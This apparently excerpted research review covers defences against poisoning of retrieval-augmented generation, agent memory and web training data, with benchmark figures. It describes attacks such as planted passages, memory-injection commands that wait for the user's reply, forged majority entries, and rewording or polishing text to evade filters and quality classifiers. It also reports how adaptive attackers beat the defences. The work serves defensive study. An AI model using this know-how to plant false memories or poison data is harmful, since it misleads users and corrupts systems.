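Consistency filters ignore style and examine how passages affect the answer. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, use a method called leave-one-out. (Cheng and colleagues gave their unrelated filter the same name.) The system answers the question from all five retrieved passages, then answers it five more times, leaving out a different passage each time. Each passage i gets the score

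Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔHᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is removed. If removing a passage changes the answer a lot (sᵢ = 0.4) and makes the model more certain (ΔHᵢ = 0.6), the score is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. A passage whose removal changes almost nothing might score 0.05. The filter discards the passage with the highest score and answers again from the rest.

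The method needs neither the right answers nor examples of attacks. On Natural Questions, with 5% to 30% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was zero in every completed test. But the attack was mild, using genuine passages that a language model had rewritten to include errors. Even without the filter, a retriever trained to rank such passages low reduced the success rate to 7.2% at 10% poisoning. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might do better and name PoisonedRAG as an important next test.

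The filter's design suggests that PoisonedRAG would be much harder to stop. When several planted passages agree, removing one leaves the answer unchanged, so none of them stands out. The filter could also discard good evidence. If only one of five passages contains the right answer, removing it may change the answer the most.

### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. The model never reads the passages together, so a planted one can't discredit the others. This should work well against an attack such as CorruptRAG, whose single text would affect only one answer out of ten.

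Combining the answers is easy when the choices are fixed, because the system can count votes. Free text is harder because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" would count as different answers. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps those that occur often enough. The model then writes the final answer from these keywords alone. Another version combines the answers as the model writes them. For each possible next word, it adds the probabilities the model gives that word after reading each passage. A probability can't exceed 1, so a single passage can add at most 1 to any word's total.

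Suppose a search for a multiple-choice question about the camera returns ten passages, two of them planted. Of the eight clean passages, six give the answer "10 metres", one gives "15 metres" and one gives no answer, so the right answer leads by five votes. The planted passages could raise "15 metres" to three votes or give "30 metres" two, but "10 metres" would still win. This holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows every detail of the system.

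In general, the result is safe if the right answer's lead among the clean passages is larger than the number of planted passages. If the clean passages had split three to two for the right answer, with three giving no answer, a one-vote lead wouldn't guarantee the result against two planted votes, though the right answer might still win.

Now suppose that six of the ten passages are planted and support "30 metres". Even if all four clean passages support "10 metres", they lose the vote six to four. With p planted passages out of ten, the largest possible lead is 10 − p, so counting votes favours the attacker unless p is four or less.

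Xiang and colleagues regard this as a limit on any method that relies only on the retrieved passages, because a human reader with the same ten passages couldn't do better. Outside evidence, such as a verified publisher or the model's own knowledge, could in principle break the deadlock, but they treat it as unavailable or unreliable.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the clean passages are right. If most of them repeat an honest mistake, the vote keeps that mistake in the answer. Operators can't see how many of the passages are planted, so they can't tell whether the guarantee applies to a particular answer.

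Tests of RobustRAG mostly assumed that one passage in a set of ten was planted. With no attack, it answered 71% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that RobustRAG's answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. They could prove this for none of ordinary RAG's answers. Against actual attacks, including PoisonedRAG, RobustRAG cut the attacks' success rates from over 90% to about 10%.

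Isolating passages makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from two pages. The operator can put passages into small groups, but this reduces the safety margin. With ten passages in pairs, two planted passages can spoil two of five groups, rather than two of ten isolated passages. Putting all ten in one group removes the isolation, as in ordinary RAG.

### Looking for planted groups

When an attacker plants several texts to support the same false answer, the texts tend to resemble one another. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, examined 900 attacked questions, and in 896 of them the planted texts were closer to each other than to the clean ones. Their filter, GuardRAG, retrieves ten documents instead of five, removes near-copies and sorts the rest into clusters of similar texts. It sets the distance that separates one cluster from another afresh for each question.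 Each cluster of at least three documents then gets a suspicion score:

S = r × log(n + 1) / σ

Here r is the cluster's similarity to the question, n is the number of documents in it, and σ is their average distance from its centre. GuardRAG adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. A tight cluster of five documents with r = 0.9 and σ = 0.3 scores about 5.4, while a looser cluster of three with r = 0.8 and σ = 0.6 scores about 1.8. GuardRAG deletes the cluster with the highest score and passes the remaining documents to the model.

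With the defense in place, PoisonedRAG's black-box texts had an average attack success rate across six models of 4% on HotpotQA, 0.8% on Natural Questions and 8% on MS MARCO. With GPT-5, the rates were 0%, 0% and 6%.

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) also uses clustering, but with the opposite rule. It retrieves 50 documents, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. Both rules make sense in the tests their designers ran. Five planted texts are half of GuardRAG's ten documents, where they form a conspicuous block, but only a tenth of TRIS's 50, where the largest cluster is probably legitimate. An operator doesn't know in advance what share of the retrieved documents is poisoned. When TRIS retrieved only five documents, attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. GuardRAG could delete legitimate documents if a close-knit group of them is retrieved with a single CorruptRAG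 text, because that group would be the only cluster large enough to delete.

TRIS adds two more checks. The first drops a document if its first 20 tokens share too many words with the question. The second has a language model answer the question without using the documents, then drop any that strongly contradict its answer. If the model isn't confident, TRIS keeps the document.

The first two checks, which form the recommended default, reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. Most of the reduction came from the word comparison, which by itself lowered the rate on Natural Questions to 4%, while clustering alone lowered it to 33%. Black-box PoisonedRAG texts stay very close to the question's wording, so the comparison detects a feature of this particular attack. White-box texts, which are tuned to the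 retriever, still succeeded 53% of the time against the default and 27.8% of the time against clustering combined with the memory check.

The memory check depends on what the model already knows. On ten questions about events after the model's training, the check abstained every time, so it removed no unpoisoned documents but also gave no protection on recent subjects, where people most need search.

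### When the attacker knows the filter

Jiao et al. and Bin Munir et al. both tested adaptive attackers. The table compares these results with those for an attacker who ignores the filter. The TRIS rows are for Natural Questions with GPT-3.5, and the GuardRAG rows are for HotpotQA with Llama-2-13B, so the two systems' rates aren't directly comparable.

| Defence | Attacker | Success without defence | Success with defence |
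|---|---|---|---|
| TRIS, default checks | Ignores the filter | 67% | 3% |
| TRIS, default checks | Rewords the planted texts | 45% | 32% |
| TRIS, all three checks | Rewords the planted texts | 45% | 15% |
| GuardRAG | Ignores the filter | 77% | 6% |
| GuardRAG | Splits the texts into two dissimilar groups | 76% | 6% |
| GuardRAG | Selects texts using the filter's own feedback | 77% | 23% |

The attacker lost almost nothing by rewording the planted texts, because nearly all of them still ranked among the top 50. Adding the memory check to TRIS halved the attack's remaining success rate and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%, but it added 16 to 19 seconds per question. Bin Munir and colleagues didn't test an attacker who also knows which models TRIS uses, and they call this the most important gap in their evaluation.

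The attacker who used GuardRAG's feedback spread the planted texts out until they no longer formed an obvious cluster. Any filter that treats agreement as suspicious can also delete honest sources, since they agree too. When the researchers added reworded copies of correct passages, with no attack, GuardRAG deleted many of them and the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 72%. Filters that treat agreement as reassuring can instead let false claims through, because models give weight to repeated claims even when the repetition adds no evidence.

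RobustRAG's guarantee covers adaptive attackers by design, as long as they control few enough passages. The two 2026 papers report very different results for it. In the GuardRAG tests, Jiao and colleagues found that attacks on RobustRAG with GPT-4o still succeeded 30% to 37% of the time, hardly better than with no defence. In the TRIS tests, Bin Munir and colleagues measured success rates of 1% to 5%. The number of planted passages probably explains much of the difference. Five of the ten candidates were planted in the GuardRAG tests, one more than the guarantee can ever cover, compared with five of 50 in the TRIS tests.

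Attacks on RobustRAG rarely succeeded in the TRIS tests, but in one setting it answered only 5% of HotpotQA questions correctly. At a better setting, in a smaller test of 30 questions, it answered 67% correctly and attacks succeeded 3% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues used a simplified version of RobustRAG and couldn't explain why the two tests differed so much. They no longer claim that TRIS stops attacks better than a well-tuned RobustRAG, only that TRIS's default checks need much less computation.

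### From test collections to live search

Most of these rates come from 100 questions per set, and some comparisons from 30. Three successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 8%, so small differences between filters are weak evidence that one works better. The questions also have short factual answers, so a program can detect a successful attack by searching the response for the false answer. A request for advice on which travel agency to use has no single right answer to check, and honest pages will disagree.

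Newer models resist planted texts better, at least when they also see genuine ones. With five planted texts among ten candidates and no defence, attacks succeeded on 77% to 87% of questions with Llama-2-13B and on 23% to 40% with GPT-4o. Jiao and colleagues report GPT-5's results only with their filter switched on, so it is unclear how much the filter helped. Rates measured on GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 probably overstate the danger for a current assistant that retrieves both planted and genuine pages. They may not overstate it when every retrieved page is planted, because the model then has no genuine page for comparison.

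In the tests, researchers put texts directly into a fixed collection. An attacker on the live web has to publish pages and get a search engine to rank them highly, which depends on more than the pages' similarity to the question. Xiang and colleagues therefore expect few planted pages among the top results. That seems reasonable for popular questions, but there may be only a few pages about an obscure product or a newly invented company name, and one person could have written most of them.

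Search agents write their own queries and may search several times before answering. In 2024, Zou and colleagues tested black-box PoisonedRAG against an early search agent built with ReAct, a framework that alternates between reasoning and searching. The attack succeeded on 72% of Natural Questions, 58% of HotpotQA and 52% of MS MARCO questions, well below its rates against ordinary RAG. One likely reason is that the attacker had tailored the planted texts to the user's question, while the agent searched in its own words. The agent searched the same fixed collections as the other systems, so these rates are a poor guide to how the attack would perform against a current agent that can open live pages and look for the original source of a claim.

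## How well can false entries be kept out of an agent's memory?

An agent that saves a false claim from a web page will later read its own note and usually treat it as established fact, whereas an assistant that searches each time may find a better page. Filters built for prompt injection miss many false notes. Defences designed for memory have done better in some of their developers' tests, but an attack published in September 2026 still succeeded between 41% and 66% of the time against most of the defences tested.

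### What a filter could check on each route

Dash and colleagues distinguish the four routes into memory by what triggers a save and what decides its content.

When a text contains an explicit command to save something, the agent stores what the text tells it to store. A filter can look for telltale wording, but checking who gave the command is more reliable, because the surrounding software can distinguish what the user typed from other text. Some planted commands get around this check by telling the agent to wait for the user's next ordinary reply before acting, as Rehberger's did in Gemini. To catch those, the filter has to compare what the user agreed to with what the agent is about to save.

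A standing policy to save useful facts has no such command. Any text can trigger a save, and the model decides what to keep, so the filter has to examine the proposed note. AM-Sentry, the defence presented in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, has a judge model score each note from 0 to 1 on the reliability of its origin (o), the trustworthiness of the information (r), how much its type resembles an instruction (t) and its future usefulness (u). Ordinary code then computes

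U = 0.6u + 0.4r and V = t × (1 − o)

and admits the note if its usefulness U is above 0.4 and its vulnerability V is below 0.6. An instruction (t = 1) in an email from an unknown sender (o = 0.2) gets V = 0.8, so the code rejects it. But suppose a client's email (o = 0.5) falsely reports that a colleague has a new address. Contact details have t = 0.1, so V is only 0.05, and the note gets in if the judge considers it useful. A plain fact has t = 0, which makes V zero whatever its origin. AM-Sentry's strictest setting also asks whether a note could change the agent's behaviour, which might catch the false address, though it might also reject a genuine change of address.

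Summaries are harder to check because they may merge the user's words and web text into the same sentences. An agent writes a summary when a session ends or grows too long, so a filter has to either leave out untrusted text before then or keep a source label on every claim. It could also count how many separate sources support a claim, because a summarising model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance.

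When an agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, a filter can check which sites the procedure contacts, which programs it runs and whether the task needed them. In an example from Dash and colleagues, the record of a successful data-pipeline setup includes fetching a configuration file from the attacker's address. Comparing the address with an approved list would catch this, but checking that the task succeeded wouldn't, because it did succeed. An agent that refines its own procedures may even count each error-free run as further evidence that the procedure works.

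Checking whether past tasks succeeded is still useful for improving an agent's performance. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a system that stores a verifier's verdict on each past task, along with the verifier's confidence and links to conflicting records, and uses this information to decide which records to retrieve, merge or retire. The system beat the strongest earlier memory method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on a set of web tasks. The tests measured the agents' task performance but not their resistance to attack.

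Even a memory built only from genuine successes can mislead an agent. *MemForm* compares pairs of conditions that differ in one respect, such as which experiences the agent keeps from the same pool, or the order in which it combines them into a policy. Changing either could make the agent behave badly later, and *MemForm* found such effects in six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. A filter that checks one entry at a time would miss this problem, because every entry is true. But the experiments set the selection and order directly, and whether an outsider could influence them depends on how the agent builds its memory.

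### Two agents with the same model

Dash and colleagues published MPBench in June 2026 to measure whether an attack gets an entry saved to an agent's memory and whether that entry affects a later session. Its 3,240 attack cases consist of 600 for each of five kinds of attack and 240 for a sixth kind, which works only on agents that write their own procedures. The benchmark also has 2,997 harmless cases. In some, the agent should save something useful, and in others it should save nothing.

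In each attack case, the user gives the agent an everyday task, such as reading an email or a file, and the material contains the planted text. After the session, a judge model checks what the agent saved. A new session then opens with a related request, and the judge checks whether the agent's response reflects the saved entry.

The researchers tested two personal assistants, OpenClaw and HERMES, with their default settings. Both ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The "later used" columns count only the entries that reached memory.

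| Attack | Signal | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: later used | HERMES: saved | HERMES: later used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Strong | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command that waits for the user's reply | Strong | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repeated claim, saved in a summary | Strong | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Invented fact | Weak | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| Invented record of a past task | Weak | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
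| Harmful step in a reusable procedure | Weak | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |
| Average | | 34% | 17% | 67% | 65% |

Taking both rates together, an average of about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES worked from start to finish.

Because the model was the same, the gap must come from how the agents handle memory. HERMES has a more permissive policy on saving, and it starts condensing its memory at 2,200 characters, a limit that a single long document can reach. It also copies its saved memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session, so the model reads any false entry each time. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. An operator can therefore reduce the risk a lot without any filter by having the agent save less and consult its notes less often, although the agent will then also remember less of what the user wanted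 it to keep.

HERMES saved invented facts more often than explicit commands, but acted on the facts half as often. That may be because a fact affects only questions related to it, while a command tells the agent what to do.

A deployed agent's rates could be higher or lower than these. The researchers tested only GPT-OSS-120B, and a stronger model might resist better. But when the planted text was in an email, web page or chat message, they put it in a labelled block and told the agent to treat it as untrusted, a warning that real agents may not get.

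### Why retraining the filters helped little

Dash and colleagues then ran four prompt-injection filters on MPBench: PIGuard, DataFilter, CommandSans and PromptArmor. They tested all four as supplied, and tested three again after retraining or adapting them to memory attacks.

| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless texts wrongly flagged | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
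| PIGuard | 38% | 0.3% | 52% | 18% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48% | 5% | 48% | 47% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 53% | 29% | 11% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 45% | 68% | 28% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61% | 9% | 73% | 43% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 1% | 84% | 43% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 62% | 3% | 74% | 42% |

PromptArmor, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, did best but still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. DataFilter flagged harmless texts more often than hostile ones, and CommandSans flagged the two almost equally often. This may be because both filters look for instructions, and some harmless cases contain legitimate requests to remember something.

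Retraining gave mixed results. PIGuard caught many more weak-signal attacks but slightly fewer strong-signal ones, and its false positive rate rose sixteenfold. CommandSans improved on every measure, especially its false positive rate. PromptArmor got slightly worse.

Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural. In their Wi-Fi example, a hostile notice and a genuine one may differ only in the web address. A classifier trained on both versions with opposite labels could tell them apart only by the address, and the next attacker will use a different one. If the classifier instead learned to distrust every sentence about re-entering passwords, it would also reject the genuine notice.

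After retraining, all three filters caught between 42% and 47% of weak-signal attacks, even though their designs are very different. This may mean that only a little under half of those texts contain a clue, such as a suggestion to skip a security step. Catching the rest would require information from outside the text, such as a list of addresses that the organisation owns. Dash and colleagues recommend checks of this kind, which compare a proposed memory with what the agent is allowed to store, do and contact.

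Products can look better than this if their tests leave out false facts. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a free tool from the software-security organisation OWASP that checks memory writes against fixed rules and can restore an earlier copy of the memory. It caught 37 of 40 attacks (92.5%), taking 59 microseconds per check. The attacks were injected commands, changes to protected entries, leaked private data and oversized entries, all of which a rule can recognise. The tool raised no false alarms on 15 harmless samples, but with so few samples, the actual false alarm rate could still be nearly 20%.

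### Genuine records and trust scores

The first well-known attacks on memory assumed more access than a web page gives. AgentPoison (2024) assumed the attacker could write entries directly into the agent's memory or knowledge base. MINJA (2025) needed only an ordinary account on a system whose users share one memory. The attacker asked questions that led the agent to save false reasoning, which later affected other users. The MINJA paper reported that more than 95% of attempts planted an entry and that, on most datasets, over 70% changed a later answer.

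Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that much of this success depended on an empty memory. They repeated the attack on an agent that looks up hospital records, trying to make it return one patient's data when asked about another. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. With six genuine records already stored, two of them about the patient in question, the rates fell to about 7% and zero. The agent retrieved the records most like the new question, and the genuine ones usually matched better. When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, the success rates rose to 38% and 27%, because the planted records were retrieved too. The experiment used a single pair of patients, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

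Sunil and colleagues also built a defence that gives each proposed memory a trust score from 0 to 1. The score depends on whether the generated code is safe and relevant to the question, whether the answer is right, and whether the text matches known attack patterns. Scores fall as entries age, and the system checks them again at retrieval.

They ran 101 hostile queries against the system with two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the system evaluated 23 entries and rejected them all, including harmless ones, so the memory was free of hostile entries only because it was empty. The highest score was 0.4. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system evaluated 151 entries and accepted 82, each with a perfect score of 1.0, though 54 of the accepted entries were hostile.

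No threshold could have separated the 54 hostile entries from the 28 harmless ones in the second run, because they all had the same score. Lowering scores as entries age wouldn't have helped either, since it affects true and false entries alike. A threshold works only if good and bad entries already score differently, and here the score mostly reflected how confident the model was. The scores didn't separate the entries even though they were partly based on comparing the agent's answers with the correct ones in the test data, which a real hospital system wouldn't have. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking any claim that one patient's records have moved against a database that the agent can't change.

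### Comparing memories with one another

A-MemGuard (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the memory that disagrees with the others. Suppose a user asks an email agent which messages to answer first, and the agent retrieves four memories. Three come from ordinary sessions and base priority on the sender and the deadline. An attacker planted the fourth, which favours anything that looks urgent. That seems like reasonable advice on its own, but it would push a phishing email to the top.

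The system has the model reason from each memory separately, reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of entities and relations, and scores how far each chain departs from the rest. If the score is above a threshold, the system drops the memory and stores the faulty chain in a separate collection of lessons. Before the agent acts, the system compares the agent's plan with those lessons and makes the model reconsider if it finds a similar one.

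Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard with GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model. The paper's headline figure is a cut of more than 95% in attack success, but this mainly describes the retrieval stage. In a health-records task, AgentPoison's success rate fell from 100% to about 2% or less at retrieval, and from 100% to between 6% and 36% in the final outcome, depending on the model and the retriever. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the final rates fell from 28–54% to 18–43%, and in one configuration only from 48% to 43%. Against an attack modelled on MINJA, A-MemGuard reduced success from 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by about ten points in some configurations and rose in others.

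Most of the protection came from the comparison. In one health-records configuration, removing the lessons raised the final attack success rate only from 36% to 41%, but removing the comparison as well raised it to 71%. Retrieving eight memories instead of four cut the rate from 36% to 4%. Sunil and colleagues found the reverse, but both results make sense. When an agent reads all its memories together, each added memory is another that could be false, whereas a vote among memories becomes more reliable as more genuine ones are added.

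The vote can also fail if hostile entries outnumber genuine ones. Wei and colleagues assume that hostile entries are a small minority, but *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard fails against an attack that fills the store with consistent forged entries until they become the majority. MemShield, the filter from Deshmukh and colleagues, might detect such a group from who wrote the entries and when. *When Agents Remember Too Much* also points out that many assistants store facts, such as an email address or a deadline. Unrelated facts don't produce comparable lines of reasoning, so there may be no consensus to check an entry against.

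### Evidence before belief

*Before It Persists* (Pandey, 2026) presents SAGE-Mem, which stores what an agent observes as evidence. It promotes an observation to a belief only when the observation has enough support from independent sources and doesn't conflict with the agent's existing beliefs. An agent that read the planted travel page would record that a website calls ABC Travel Support the official provider, but it wouldn't believe the claim until something other than that page supported it.

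Pandey tested SAGE-Mem on long conversations that included images and planted, unsupported claims. The comparison system, which filters only at retrieval, saved every planted claim, while SAGE-Mem saved 0.4% of them. The share of retrievals containing planted material fell from 15.8% to zero in the test. Allowing for chance, Pandey reports the rate as at most 0.2%. But the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed while under attack also fell, from 66% to 42%, or from 64% to 46% at the more conservative setting described in *Before It Persists*. Another method, RSum, did nearly as well on all three measures, so the gain may not depend on separating evidence from belief.

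SAGE-Mem had more difficulty with web browsing. In a test with five kinds of attack, some hidden in images or captions, it stored 26% of the planted claims, and 56% of attacks succeeded at retrieval. A version with special rules for browsing reduced those rates to 4% and 37%, but completed only about 10% of the legitimate tasks. On a narrower set of 388 attempts to overwrite an answer, the general version let 65% through. Another browsing version blocked them all and completed 15.5% of tasks, compared with 16% when there was no attack. The design evidently needs rules specific to the source of the text.

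Requiring independent support works well for claims that many people publish, such as a company's phone number, but poorly for private facts, such as a hotel booking that may appear in only one email. The system also has to judge whether sources are independent, and an attacker could meet the requirement by posting the same claim on two apparently unrelated sites.

### An attack that never saw the defences

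In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (September 2026), Zang, Wang and colleagues tested eight defences against planted text that they had optimised on their own undefended copies of agents. The attacker didn't know which defence was in place and got no feedback from it. The planted claims were often ordinary, such as a false figure for a family's holiday budget, which no filter could recognise as false from the sentence alone.

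Their main measure, the attack utilization rate, counts a case only if the planted content got into memory, came back in a later session and led the agent to do or say what the attacker wanted. It is a share of all attempts, unlike MPBench's rate for later use. It doesn't include the chance that an agent finds the attacker's page, because the researchers always placed the text among the results of a tool call, normally as one of three items. With ten items and no defence, the rate fell to about half. Without any planted text, the agents did what the attacker wanted in 0.35% of cases.

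The ranges in the table cover four combinations of agent, memory system and model.

| Defence | What it does | Attack utilization rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 67–73% |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects statistically odd text from tools | Little change |
| Llama Guard | Looks for malicious instructions in text from tools | 59–63% |
| Dedicated GPT-5.4 detector | Looks for attempts to manipulate memory in text from tools | 51–57% |
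| Warning in the agent's instructions | Tells the agent to distrust retrieved memories | 53–61% |
| A-MemGuard | Compares lines of reasoning | 51–57% |
| Provenance labels | Give memories that came from tools less weight | 51–56% |
| Preference for recent memories | Gives older entries less weight | 49–66% |
| Conflict resolution | Finds and merges entries that disagree | 41–48% |

The GPT-5.4 detector's result is the most telling, because it was a recent model looking specifically for this kind of attack. It lowered the attack's success rate by about 16 percentage points, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time. This fits MPBench, where a capable filter also missed most of the texts that looked like ordinary facts. A-MemGuard did no better than the detector, and much worse than in its developers' tests. Those tests used different attacks and older models, but the gap may also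 be partly because the stored facts contained little reasoning for A-MemGuard to compare.

The provenance labels worked by making the agent rely less on what it retrieved, and left retrieval itself almost unchanged, so a persuasive entry can still convince the agent. A rule in the surrounding code that forbids the agent from taking certain actions based on an untrusted memory would be stricter, but the researchers tested neither such a rule nor SAGE-Mem.

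Genuine entries gave less protection than in the hospital experiment. Each agent's memory held 1,000 genuine entries, including the correct answers to the test questions, and without a defense the attack still succeeded about 70% of the time. With 3,000 entries, it succeeded 59% to 69% of the time.

Conflict resolution probably did best because those correct answers were present and contradicted the planted ones. When an agent first learns of a subject from the attacker's page, its memory contains nothing that contradicts the claim.

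## Do training-data filters remove false or poisoned text?

Developers have to filter web text before training starts, because they can't delete a page from a finished model the way they could delete a note from an agent's memory. Their filters discard most pages, including much planted text. But the common filters check a page's language, layout and style, and none checks whether it is true, so a well-written false page is about as likely to pass as an accurate one.

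### From web page to training text

Most public training sets start from Common Crawl. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens to its pages in the pipeline behind Dolma 3, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI. Suppose this pipeline receives the camera maker's support page, including the visitor's false comment that a camera is waterproof to 30 metres.

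An extraction program removes a web page's code, menus and other boilerplate and keeps the main text, often with the comments. A small classifier estimates the probability that the text is English, and the pipeline keeps the page only if that probability is above 0.65. Fixed rules reject pages that come from blocked addresses, are too short, contain too many symbols or keep repeating themselves. Another program removes near-copies of other pages. Finally, a quality classifier scores the page, and the pipeline keeps it if the score is above the minimum for its subject. The order of the middle steps varies between datasets.

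*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes the preparation of French web text for a family of French and English models. Filtering rules cut the text from 5.8 trillion tokens to 3.5 trillion, and duplicate removal then cut it to 822 billion, or 14% of the original.

The filters would probably keep or remove the false comment along with the page around it, because they assess whole pages. Removing duplicates wouldn't help much even if someone posted the same comment under a thousand articles, since the articles would differ. When Graf and colleagues added a duplicate filter, the same number of their test pages got through.

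### How a small model learns to grade pages

Running a large language model on billions of pages would cost too much, so developers use it to train a cheaper one. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) describe this process for FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from the large web dataset FineWeb. The developers used Llama 3 70B to grade a sample of pages for educational value, from 0 to 5, then trained a model with 110 million parameters to predict those grades. They used this quality classifier to grade the remaining pages. Developers typically keep pages that score at least 3 or 4.

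Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset uses two classifiers of the same design, both trained on other models' grades. The classifier for DCLM, another public dataset, was trained to tell good text from general web text. The good examples were popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and synthetic instructions with answers.

To avoid favouring school material, Godey and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B label 500,000 pages as low, medium or high quality based on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness. They then trained a small classifier on the labels. In a test on 10,000 pages, the classifier gave the same label as the large model 81% of the time, and most of its errors were between neighbouring labels. Of the 1,462 pages that the large model rated low, the classifier rated 77 high. It could process 20,000 pages a second, and it graded 6.5 billion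 English pages in about 2,800 hours of GPU time.

Although accuracy was one of the criteria, neither model looked anything up. The small classifier learned to predict which pages the larger model would rate as accurate. It read only the first 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) of each page, so a comment at the foot of a long article might not affect the grade.

Developers designed these classifiers to get a better model from the same amount of text, and the classifiers do that. Godey and colleagues trained four small models on 50 billion tokens each. The first used an unfiltered English crawl, the second used the pages in it that their classifier rated high, the third used the top-scoring tenth, and the fourth used FineWeb-Edu. The last two models had the best average scores on five tests of science and everyday reasoning.

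Some of the benefit may come from test questions that leaked into the training data. Godey and colleagues hid 35 questions from standard benchmarks among 99,965 web pages and had four classifiers rank them all. DCLM's classifier put every question from two of the three benchmarks in the top 5%. A developer who keeps only that 5% makes such questions about 20 times more common in the training data. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the questions highly, perhaps because exam questions look educational.

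### Encyclopedia style raises the score

If a classifier rewards a certain style, a page can score higher without containing anything new. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested this on 100,000 random pages from FineWeb. They instructed a large model, Qwen 2.5 72B, to rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, then compared the scores of the two versions. The last column below gives the share of pages that scored 2 or lower in the original but passed a threshold of 3 after rewriting.

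| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Newly admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, Mixtral version | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, Nemotron version | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

These shares come from the body of the paper. The abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, which is closer to the body's figure for the Mixtral version. At a stricter threshold of 4, FineWeb-Edu's classifier still admitted about 1% of the rewritten pages. In a separate test of pages sorted into 26 subjects, rewriting raised FineWeb-Edu's average score in every subject.

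A rewritten page can deserve its higher score, because a clear structure makes the same facts easier to learn and the classifiers are supposed to measure educational value. The rewriting model may have changed the content slightly, so the shares are approximate. But anyone who wants a false page in the training data can have a model polish it, and the test suggests that this would help a small but useful share of rejected pages pass the filter.

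Part of the problem comes from the large model's grades. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three students grade each of 100 pages by FineWeb-Edu's criteria. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, so a classifier trained on such a model's grades is probably too generous as well. However, the researchers chose pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

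### How often a planted comment gets through

Graf and colleagues developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate how often text that an outsider adds to a web page ends up in training data. They multiply the probabilities that the page has a comment section, that the extraction program keeps the comment, and that the page then passes the filters.

For the first, they looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found them on 3.4%. For the others, they replaced the comments in saved copies of pages with short planted texts, so they never posted anything on a live site. The extraction program kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the remaining pages, 28.8% passed the fixed rules, 40.4% of those passed the English check, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier. Multiplying these three rates gives 0.055. The overall estimate is therefore

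0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13% of pages. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

The planted text hardly changed how many pages passed the filters. With their original comments, 7.2% of the pages passed, compared with 5.5% with the planted ones, a difference Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. A page with a planted comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia scored about 300 times the minimum for its subject. Having a language model revise the comments over several rounds, with feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve their chances of passing. This makes sense if whether a comment passes depends mainly on the page around it.

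The 0.13% figure is probably too high, because it assumes that anyone can post on any page with comments. In a separate count of 372,883 such pages, only 84,429, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. If those pages survive at the same rates, the estimate falls to about 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters would lower it further. The estimate also applies to only one public pipeline, and the large AI companies may crawl and filter differently.

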